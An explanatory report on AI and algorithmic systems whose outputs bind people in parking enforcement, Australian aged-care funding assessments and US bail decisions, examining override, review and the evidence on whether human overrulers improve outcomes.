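# AI systems that issue binding decisions in courts, in policy-making and on personal conduct

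## What is a binding AI decision?

A binding AI decision is an output of an AI system that itself changes a person's rights or duties, and that the person must follow unless a reviewer sets it aside. Courts, government agencies and companies usually use AI only to advise on questions about people, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend or whether a family qualifies for a benefit. In those cases, the system produces a recommendation, score or draft that an official can reject before it affects anyone.

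Lawyers distinguished binding decisions from advice long before software could produce either. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a decision is "binding in its entirety", while recommendations and opinions have "no binding force" (EUR-Lex).

AI systems that issue binding decisions have no agreed name. "Regulatory AI" often means AI that assists a regulator. The OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* covers uses such as searching thousands of existing laws for gaps and overlaps. The Ministry for Regulation's *AI in Regulation*, written for New Zealand's regulators, allows AI to scan and sort but reserves the weighing of evidence for people. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, use a broader concept that covers sustained, intentional attempts to use algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk, which includes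 advice as well as commands. Dolidze (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Decision-Making*, finds that "robot judge" can also mean anything from a system that supports a judge's analysis to one that rules alone.

A narrower definition of regulatory AI is an automated system that issues binding decisions on people or organisations. This definition is more useful for asking when people must obey a machine's output. Laws that control AI developers are a separate subject.

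This report covers binding AI decisions in three fields. In justice, the decision would be a court's judgment or an arbitral award, which is the final decision of a private arbitrator whom the parties agreed to obey. Government and corporate policy includes single decisions, such as a tax assessment, and general rules that bind everyone they cover. In personal conduct, a system penalises or excludes an individual for something they did, such as speeding or breaking a platform's terms of use.

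### Legal effect, finality and enforcement

The word "binding" covers three properties, and a decision can have one without the others: legal effect, finality and enforcement. Legal effect means that the decision changes someone's rights or duties. Finality is how hard the decision is to undo. Enforcement is what happens to people who ignore it.

An English parking penalty has all three, and the Department for Transport's *Statutory guidance for local authorities in England on civil enforcement of parking* sets out the details. Suppose a camera records a car stopping at a bus stop. A council may send a parking penalty by post on camera evidence alone in only a few places, including bus stops, bus lanes and the zig-zag markings outside schools. The legal effect of the penalty is that the car's owner owes the council money, even if someone else was driving.

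The penalty becomes final as time limits pass. The owner has 28 days to send the council a formal objection and, if the council rejects it, another 28 days to appeal to an independent adjudicator. Penalties left on the windscreen, but not those sent by post, also have an earlier, informal stage. An owner who pays within 21 days pays half. The surcharge for doing nothing is 50%, and if the penalty is still unpaid 14 days after the council serves notice of the surcharge, the council may apply to recover the sum as though a county court had ordered it.

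A decision can have full legal effect with almost no enforcement. Owners of diplomatic cars must pay parking penalties like anyone else, but the Department for Transport tells councils not to send them the follow-up notice that could lead to court, since many diplomats are immune from civil claims. The council records the debt, and once a year the Foreign Office collects the details and asks for payment. Conversely, a private platform can enforce its decision immediately by locking a user out, whatever a court might later hold about the user's rights.

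A decision can also be final in practice because its effects can't be undone. A council can refund a wrong parking charge, but nobody can give back the months a person wrongly spent without care or income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, calls for a plan to repair errors in decisions that could do serious harm, and for more scrutiny of them than of decisions whose effects are brief and easily reversed.

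### Five steps from advice to command

Automation can take over part or all of a decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission Australia's federal laws, lists systems that match data, summarise a case, support or recommend a decision, or make one. The list does not cover who can stop or undo the output. An override is a person's power to replace the output before it takes effect. A review is a check by a senior official, a tribunal or a court after the decision has been issued. Adding override and review gives five steps: information, recommendation, a default that a person may override, a decision without override but with review, and a decision without review. A hypothetical bus-stop penalty issued by an English council can illustrate each step.

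When the system supplies only information, it reports that a vehicle with a certain registration number was at a bus stop from 9.02 to 9.06. A council officer decides whether that was a contravention and whether to penalise it. If the software has misread the number plate, the officer can correct the mistake before the owner hears of it.

With a recommendation, the system adds a conclusion, "issue a penalty", but an officer still decides whether to send the notice and can correct errors first. Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* (2026) describes a similar city programme. The city holds the officer responsible for the outcome, and the officer may have to visit the scene and take more photographs because the AI cannot fully interpret temporary signs and unusual conditions.

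If a penalty notice goes out at midnight unless an officer stops it, the system in effect decides every case that no officer opens. The officer has the same power to reject the notice as before, but an unread file, which used to produce no penalty, now produces one. After midnight, the owner has to object to get an error corrected. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) likewise treat a recommendation as a decision once software applies it automatically.

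Next the council removes the override and keeps the review, as Australia did with its aged-care assessment tool. The notice now goes out as soon as the system generates it, and no officer can hold it back. Once the owner objects, council staff can correct an error, and they have up to 56 days to answer. The owner can then appeal to an adjudicator. Officials still have a good deal of power, because an English council may cancel a penalty at any point, even where the contravention is beyond doubt, but they can no longer use that power before the owner receives a demand. Finding errors is now up to the owner, who must notice the mistake and gather evidence, and who may lose the half-price offer while the council considers the objection.

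In a decision without review, the system issues the charge, nobody may hear a challenge, and the council could collect the money the same day. Engineers might repair the software for the next driver, but no one has the power to correct this driver's penalty. English parking enforcement does not make decisions this way, because a driver can challenge the charge before an adjudicator, and the courts can review a council that acts unfairly.

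How much human judgement is lost when the override is removed depends on where people exercised it before. For parking, the Department for Transport wants discretion to rest mainly with the office staff who consider challenges, partly to protect officers on the street from accusations of favouritism or bribery. Most of the judgement therefore comes after the penalty is issued, so automating the penalty removes relatively little of it. Automating a decision would be a much bigger change if the front-line official's judgement was the only human judgement involved.

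The person who legally makes a decision may also differ from the person or system that actually makes it. A system needs express authority from parliament to make decisions under Australian federal legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel also requires the legislation to name an official who is ultimately responsible, typically by treating the system's decision as that official's own. The head of a department can therefore be treated in law as having made thousands of decisions that nobody in the department has read.

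### Binding in law and binding in practice

A recommendation can also bind in practice, if nobody ever departs from it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes officials who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to make their own, and others who follow the computer to limit their own responsibility. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, also makes officials less likely to depart from a recommendation.

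Careful review does not always catch a mistake. Jalopnik's *The Dutch Are Using AI To Ticket Cars* describes parking enforcement in the Netherlands in which camera cars photograph parked vehicles and officers review the pictures. If a disabled driver's permit is properly displayed but out of the camera's view, the officer will approve a wrong penalty however carefully they study the photograph. The power to override a decision is useful only if the person holding it can find out a fact that the system lacked, which is why the power to go and look at the street matters in the programme that Route Fifty describes.

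Outsiders cannot easily tell which systems bind in practice. If officials change one output in a thousand, they may be approving the rest without checking, or they may be checking carefully and finding that the system is nearly always right. To distinguish the two, one would have to know not only the override rate but also how often the system was wrong in the cases that officials approved.

The difference also matters in law, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions. These are decisions in which no person takes a meaningful part before they are issued. The difference matters to the person affected because an official who has always followed the system could still depart from it if given a good enough reason, whereas if no official can override the system, there is no one to persuade until the review.

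### Rules, scores and language

Three kinds of system can issue binding decisions. They differ in how predictable they are, what reasons they can give and how they handle discretion, which is a decision-maker's legal freedom to choose between lawful outcomes.

A rules-based system applies conditions written by people and learns nothing from data. For example, English councils may not penalise a driver who overstays in a permitted parking place by ten minutes or less, and a programmer can write that rule as a line of code comparing two times. Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regulation and Policy* that a procedure of this sort should always give the same outcome for the same input. The driver can work out the result in advance, and the reason for the decision is the rule itself. Such systems suit fields like tax and social security, where detailed rules leave little to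 judgement, but they handle vague standards and conflicting rules badly. Much of this software is not AI in the EU's legal sense, since the European Commission excludes programs that only execute rules defined by people. It still belongs in the subject because a penalty costs the driver the same whichever kind of program issued it.

A scoring model uses patterns in past data to give a person or case a number. A model trained on labelled images might estimate a probability of 0.83 that a car is parked rather than held up in traffic. To turn that score into a decision, somebody must choose a cut-off. A council that penalises every score above 0.8 will charge this owner, while a council with a cut-off of 0.9 will not. A higher cut-off means fewer wrongful penalties but more missed violations, so choosing it is a matter of policy, even if it looks like a technical setting. An unchanged model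 will normally return the same score for the same image, but the owner is unlikely to be able to predict that score, and it comes without reasons that anyone could dispute.

Language models learn from large amounts of text by predicting what comes next, and can read submissions and write reasoned decisions. This makes them useful in cases that the other two kinds handle poorly. For example, an owner may ask an English council to cancel a penalty for "compelling reasons" in the particular circumstances, and no programmer could list all such reasons beforehand. A rules-based system cannot take into account a letter about a breakdown on the way to hospital, but a language model can read the letter, compare it with the council's published policy and draft an answer. Dolidze considers generative AI, which includes language models, especially relevant to courts because it can simulate legal reasoning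 and justification as well as classify. Language models are somewhat less predictable, however, since the same letter may get a different answer on a second run or if it is worded differently. Their reasons also need to be treated with care, because a model can write a persuasive explanation that does not describe how it arrived at the result.

A machine that is able to exercise discretion may not be legally allowed to. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives examples of signs that a statute grants discretion, such as the word "may" or a test like "fit and proper person". It also repeats the 2004 conclusion of Australia's Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, that systems that make decisions generally suit only non-discretionary matters. One worry was that a fixed program would stop officials from considering each case on its merits, which lawyers call fettering a discretion. The software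 of 2004 could not make sense of a driver's letter. Language models have considerably weakened that practical objection, but the legal one remains. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion personally, and the Ombudsman tells agencies to take independent legal advice before they automate any.

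## What happened when an advisory algorithm was made binding?

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is software that sets how much public money an older person can get for care at home. In early trials, human assessors could override its result. They still do nearly all the work they did before, but since 1 November 2025 they have had to accept the result for anyone who needs ongoing home care. An applicant who disagrees has to ask for a review afterwards.

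### From an assessor's visit to a funding level

The assessors work for organisations under contract to the federal health department. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and asks about their daily life, health and any help they already have. Officials described the process at a Senate hearing in April 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. A complex case can take up to three hours, and about 24% of assessments happen by phone.

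The assessor enters the answers, using one or more of 11 standard clinical tools where they apply. The algorithm first classifies what the person can do, then accounts for how far existing help meets their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make the case more complicated than others with similar abilities. The result is either a level of funding under Support at Home (the main home-care programme), a place in a more basic programme, or a finding that the person is not eligible for ongoing help.

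The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm rules-based, which is true of its first two layers, whose criteria appear in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. The third layer consists of regression equations, which the Rules omit, according to an official's email that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. Regression equations give each factor a numerical weight, usually estimated from past cases, so the tool is partly a scoring model. It does not learn as it runs and cannot interpret written text. Assessors can type notes in free-text fields, but these go into the person's support plan and do not affect the funding level.

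Finally, an assessment delegate, a person with the legal power to decide, issues the classification. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if they could not change anything. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that the decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represented the person. The legal decision-maker is therefore still human, but judges only the inputs to the calculation.

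A separate algorithm adds up points to decide how long the person waits. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, the system's independent watchdog, describes the scale in its submission *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026). Someone who lives alone (1 point), has dementia (1 point) and urgently needs care at home (2 points) scores 4, one point short of the "urgent" category. People in that category should receive care within a month, but at the end of 2025 it included only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue.

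### How assessors lost the override

Development of the tool began in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people and could override its results. A three-month national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 real assessments, which the department used to build its classification system.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to check the trial data, and released the firm's review. The consultants mainly judged whether the data could support a system that would run alongside funding assessments without determining them. They thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. Their brief did not cover whether the algorithm would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker, a question the department was at that stage leaving to later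 testing.

According to Greg Pugh, the department's lead official at the hearing, the government decided to remove the override while preparing the 2024–25 budget. Assessors seem to have expected to keep it. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that they had been told they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's output. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the resulting system a betrayal of the group's intentions. The Senate also heard, according to the website Aged Care Guide, that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the government removed the override.

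In October 2025, with the new Aged Care Act about to take effect, officials were still working out what to tell assessors. According to an email of 14 October, section 78 of the Act required a delegate to classify people by the criteria and methods in the Rules. Five days later an official commented on example scenarios and warned that draft instructions "still run into the authority issue", apparently meaning that assessors had no legal power to depart from the Rules. The department withheld the legal advice itself.

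The new assessment manual came out on 31 October, one day before it applied. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. They were not allowed to use the override to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The function stayed in the software, and anyone who used it would have to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. A legal rule and an instruction to staff made the result binding, while the software still allowed overrides.

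In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026), an opposition senator, objected that section 81-10 does not mention overriding. Scarr sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and said nothing put before it had suggested that guidelines would forbid the practice. Both sides can be right about the text, because a rule that fixes the criteria for every level prevents an assessor from choosing a different level, even if the word "override" never appears. The change may have attracted so little notice because a legislator could read the Rules as a description of the funding levels and miss that they also removed the assessor's discretion.

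### The department's case

The department's main argument is consistency. Pugh told the senators that under the old system people with similar clinical needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors put about 20–25% of home-care recipients at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Differences in need are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, although the figures don't show which jurisdictions assessed people correctly. Pugh also cited $4 billion in unspent home-care funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, since people also leave money unspent when they cannot find a provider.

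Consistency matters more when money is limited, because a generous assessor in one town may lengthen the wait for people elsewhere. Overrides that only raised funding would make that problem worse. A department that wants equal treatment therefore has a reason to refuse overrides rather than just discourage them.

The department also argues that many errors begin with what assessors enter. In Pugh's words, the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". A fair amount of evidence supports this. The Inspector-General heard from assessors that older people often understate how much help they need, and an assessor has little chance to notice this over the telephone. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two former assessors described corner-cutting, poor training and unrealistic workloads. Open Forum's *Australia’s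 aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that each of the 11 clinical tools has its own error rate and the errors compound. If an assessor used four tools, each with an independent 5% chance of a wrong score, nearly one assessment in five would contain at least one mistake, though not every mistake would change the funding level.

Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that correct answers can still produce a wrong result, as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports. According to the Inspector-General, this could happen because the algorithm assesses physical function first and gives it disproportionate weight, so a person who can move well may be heading for a low funding level before it takes dementia into account. For example, if someone is physically able to shower but would forget to turn off the hot water, the assessor can record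 both facts accurately and the algorithm may still rate the person as fairly independent.

Taylor Fry found that assessors hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the 2023 trial, until the department reminded them to, so the trial data on cognition may have been thin. This doesn't show that the algorithm underrates dementia, but assessors with the power to override it could have corrected any such errors case by case while the department investigated.

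### Reviews and complaints

Requests for review rose steeply once the result became binding. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by opposition politician David Batt that cites evidence to the Senate, gives 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The monthly rate was about 14 times higher than before. At the April hearing, Pugh gave a lower figure of around 800, which covered requests under the new Act about decisions by assessment organisations.

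Even the higher number is small compared with the number of assessments. Assessors completed more than 200,000 in 2024–25, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). If they kept up that pace, a little over 1% of results led to a request.

By the April hearing, the department had finalised 181 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13%. A later count in the Aged Care Guide lists 92 decisions affirmed and 132 varied or set aside. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. If those requests are excluded, reviewers changed 59% of the decisions. That should worry the department, but it is not the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and many people with wrong results probably never ask. A changed decision might also reflect a mistake in the assessor's entries,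 which the department would count in favour of its own argument.

Complaints came from organisations as well as applicants. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in higher funding levels, and a collection of examples doesn't show how common the errors are, though 150 are enough to look for a pattern.

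It is hard to tell how much of this came from losing the override, because there was no control group of assessors who kept it and much else changed on the same day. Support at Home replaced the previous programme and introduced new charges for many services, and applications for financial hardship assistance rose by 88% in the first two months. Queues were also long before the change. The Australian National Audit Office counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025. Some of the people who asked for a review may have been unhappy with the new programme's funding levels, regardless of whether a person or an algorithm applied them.

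### Correction after the decision

The numbers are not enough to isolate the effect of the override, but the procedure clearly changed. Previously, the assessor who had just interviewed the applicant could override a bad result before it took effect. Now the applicant or a registered supporter has to send the department a written request within 28 days of receiving the decision.

This moves the work from assessors to applicants, who are much less able to do it. An assessor can recognise an odd result because they see many cases, while an applicant has to work out from a single notice that a different level would have been right. If the Inspector-General is correct about the design fault, it most affects people with dementia, who are among the least likely to notice the error or write a letter about it in time. Outcomes will also be inconsistent, because applicants with an attentive daughter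 or son will do better than those without.

A wrong answer in an assessment is still fairly easy to fix, because the delegate can request a correction within 42 days. The Act ties the classification to the Rules, so a reviewer can presumably correct the answers but cannot reject the level that correct answers produce, even if the algorithm is faulty. If so, a person who was assessed accurately but classified wrongly would have no remedy until the government changed the Rules.

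The points for priority took no account of a diagnosis of motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can progress within months, so patients could wait in the same queue as people whose condition was stable. On 6 June 2026 the government amended the Rules to give anyone with the diagnosis the 5 points needed for urgent care. A human assessor who overlooked the diagnosis would have harmed only the people on that assessor's list, but the points system applied the same error across the country for seven months. The correction also reached everyone at once, whereas retraining thousands of assessors to treat the disease as urgent would have been slower and less reliable.

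The department may also have lost information about the tool's errors. When someone who has met the person concerned overrides the tool and gives a written reason, they are reporting an error. Officials at the April hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. The department promised to monitor outcomes, but it now depends more on applicants to find errors.

### Attempts to restore human judgement

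The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry and called for human oversight and accessible review. In June the government began a "rapid review" of the priority system, but The Weekly Source (2026) confirmed that it did not include human oversight.

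On 2 July the Senate passed a bill, against the government's opposition, that would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, responded by promising that the government would design its own form of intervention (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Because the bill would let assessors correct only underestimates, it would do nothing about the overgenerous assessments that the department says it was trying to end.

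The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. At that date, assessors still had no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman also found the department in breach of two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The commission wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a way to have them reviewed, and publish the rules and algorithms behind them. It also wanted a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

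The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The official was right about the mathematics, since regression equations are easy to inspect once published, but a simple formula does not help an applicant who cannot see it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report, and the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

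The department defended its testing by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 from 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Critics who say the algorithm was never trialled are overstating their case, but the department has not pointed to a trial of the current version under the current law. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, so a year after the change there was no public estimate of how often it gets people's needs wrong.

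The main recommendation was a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its own narrower plan for a review route in exceptional circumstances, which should open in January 2027. Assessment organisations would send the head of the department cases that the tool had failed to capture. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

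The planned route would at least let a professional raise concerns, so less would depend on the applicant. The Inspector-General of Aged Care thinks it falls well short of an override, because the assessor could refer a case but not decide it. Much will depend on what the department accepts as exceptional. A rare disease would probably qualify, but a person with dementia who can still walk and dress might not, because such cases are ordinary in home care.

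## Are decisions better when a person can overrule the machine?

A person who can overrule a machine can correct its mistakes, but can also overturn its correct decisions. Whether decisions improve depends on which happens more often. The fullest evidence comes from American criminal courts, where judges see a risk score and are free to ignore it. In one large city, about nine in ten judges did worse when they overrode the score than if they had followed it, and the rest did better.

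### Corrected errors and new errors

For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers determine the result. Call the machine's error rate e. Let c be the share of its errors that an official corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the official wrongly overturns. Some errors remain because the official missed them, e(1 − c), and others are new, (1 − e)f. The error rate with an override is therefore:

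e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The override reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, that is, if more than half of the official's overrides are right.

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. An official reviews the decisions and corrects half the errors, leaving 50. If the official also overturns 2% of the 900 correct decisions, that adds 18 errors, for a total of 68. If the official overturns 10% of them, that adds 90, and the total of 140 is higher than the 100 errors the machine made alone.

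| Machine's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Correct results overturned (f) | Error rate with override | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

In the last row, engineers have improved the machine until it gets only 20 claims in 1,000 wrong. The official is as careful as in the first row, but now corrects 10 errors and makes about 20 new ones, because there are 980 correct results to spoil and only 20 wrong ones to fix. The override, which was clearly worth having with the less accurate machine, is now harmful.

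Officials who ignore the machine and decide every case themselves make as many errors as they would without it. To improve on a machine that is more accurate than they are, officials have to accept most of its results and overrule it only where it is probably wrong, which takes a different skill from deciding cases well.

The same calculation applies to a review after the decision, but e is usually much higher because people mostly challenge results that look wrong to them. If half the challenged results are wrong and the reviewer corrects half of those, the review reduces errors as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than half of the correct ones. A review is therefore less likely than an override to do net harm, but it doesn't help people who never ask for one, as in Australian aged care.

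### What would the detained defendants have done?

To measure e, c and f, a researcher has to know which decisions were right. Researchers can come closer to knowing this for bail than for most legal decisions. A judge decides whether to release an arrested person until trial, often with the help of a scoring model that estimates the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. If the judge releases the person, the court later learns whether either happened.

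*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores and separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges make better decisions with it. A good result on one question does not guarantee a good result on the next, since even an accurate score cannot improve decisions if judges disregard it.

Bail tools predict misbehavior better than guesswork, but not very well, and they make many errors that a judge could correct. One common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to misbehave had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Guesswork would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Studies of six bail tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

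Comparing the tools with judges is harder, because researchers cannot observe how the people whom judges detained would have behaved if released. Someone in jail cannot skip a hearing or break into a house, so if the algorithm would have released that person, researchers cannot check whether its decision was right. They could assume that a detainee would have behaved like a released defendant of the same age and record. But the judge may have treated the two differently because of something missing from the data, such as a threat to a witness, and the assumption would then make the algorithm look safer than it is.

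The missing outcomes also limit what judges can learn. They may well hear about it when they release someone dangerous, but they never find out that a person they jailed would have been harmless. Feedback seems to matter in this sort of task. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that algorithms outperformed people by a particularly wide margin when the participants got no immediate feedback on their answers.

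Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used bail cases from New York City to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore observe how defendants released by lenient judges behaved and use them as counterparts for similar defendants jailed by strict judges. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the simulated algorithm could reduce crime (mainly failures to appear) by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduce the share jailed by up to 41.9% with no change in crime.

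The judges' main weakness was inconsistency. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released risky people accused of minor offences and jailed safer people accused of serious ones. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did at reducing crime, presumably because it applied their usual practice consistently.

A later analysis of the same data gives less support to full automation. Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Substituting an algorithm where those mistakes occurred was a clear improvement, but whether replacing every human decision was better depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

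### Nine judges in ten

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode an algorithm's recommendations, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those for release and 54% of those for detention.

A judge may depart from a recommendation simply because they are more lenient than the tool's designers, which is a difference of policy rather than a mistake about the defendant. To exclude such differences, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 83% with the lowest scores. They filled in the missing outcomes by comparing judges who released different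 shares of similar defendants, then extending the trend to a hypothetical judge who released them all.

On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The number of people released is the same in both cases, so for each extra defendant who misbehaved, the judge needlessly jailed another. With about 83% of defendants released, judges made roughly two more mistakes of each kind per 100 defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

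The better judges were similar to the rest in politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not use. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

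Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they released a smaller share of other defendants over the next few work periods. Their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The better judges showed no such drop.

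Aims other than preventing misconduct probably explain little of the result, because the law in this city allowed judges no other aim and the results were similar for different types of misconduct and different groups of defendants. A more serious limitation is that conditions were poor for careful judgement. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to anyone. The study therefore shows how people use an override in a hurry, though many officials would also be in a hurry when using one.

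### Why a randomised trial favoured the judge

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges' decisions, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment scores an arrested person using their age and eight or so facts about their criminal history. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit.

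The early data, on 1,891 cases, showed almost no overall effect from giving the judge the score. The judge released people on a signed promise in 705 of the 948 cases with the score and 705 of the 943 without it. Defendants' later behaviour barely differed either.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the same trial to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone. The algorithm did not set bail for any defendant in the trial, so its performance could be estimated only within upper and lower bounds. Even so, it would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, without a significant improvement in identifying people who would go on to offend or fail to appear.

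The cut-off probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 37% of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, imposed cash bail in about 25%. Only about 6% of defendants committed a new violent crime, so a stricter system was almost certain to impose cash bail on more people who posed no such danger. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in strictness by holding the release rate constant. An algorithm can be better than a judge at ranking defendants by risk and still apply a cut-off that is too strict. If that is the problem, a court can correct it for everyone by moving the cut-off, without an override in each case.

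The Wisconsin judge also had more information, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes a defence lawyer's description of the defendant's job and family. This may have made the judge's departures from the recommendation better than those of judges working from a standard report.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with Llama 3, a language model from 2024, which they instructed to decide as a Dane County judge would. It too was harsher than the judge and imposed more unnecessary cash bail. This is weak evidence about today's language models, because they are far more capable and Llama 3 was given only a dozen facts about each person and none of the written material in the case.

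In sentencing, too, judges often depart from scores. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the tool's advice implied, and that the advice influenced sentencing less over time. They estimated that following it consistently would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending.

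Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The effects have been limited because judges have felt free to ignore the scores, which suggests that making the scores binding would be a much bigger change than introducing them was.

### Automation bias

Officials who can overrule a machine may still accept its output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a parking officer overlooks a car that the camera did not flag. In a commission error, the person follows the system against the evidence, as when the officer approves a penalty even though the photograph shows a valid permit. The paper cites a study in which London police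 using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

An official who accepts everything the machine decides corrects none of its errors and overturns none of its correct decisions, so the error rate is the same as if the machine's decisions were binding. The harm is that the agency and the public believe someone is checking. Partial deference can make decisions worse, because officials may accept many of the machine's errors while still rejecting some of its correct decisions.

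However, judges who often agree with a recommendation may not be deferring to it. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases where the judge saw it and about 70% of cases where the judge did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and the frequent overrides support this finding.

When officials do defer to an algorithm, they may be avoiding blame rather than failing to pay attention. Albright, an economist, studied bail cases in which some judges' decisions came with an algorithmic recommendation and others did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) similarly model a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty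 if rejected. If this is right, training officials to be more attentive will achieve little unless the agency also protects them when a reasonable override turns out badly.

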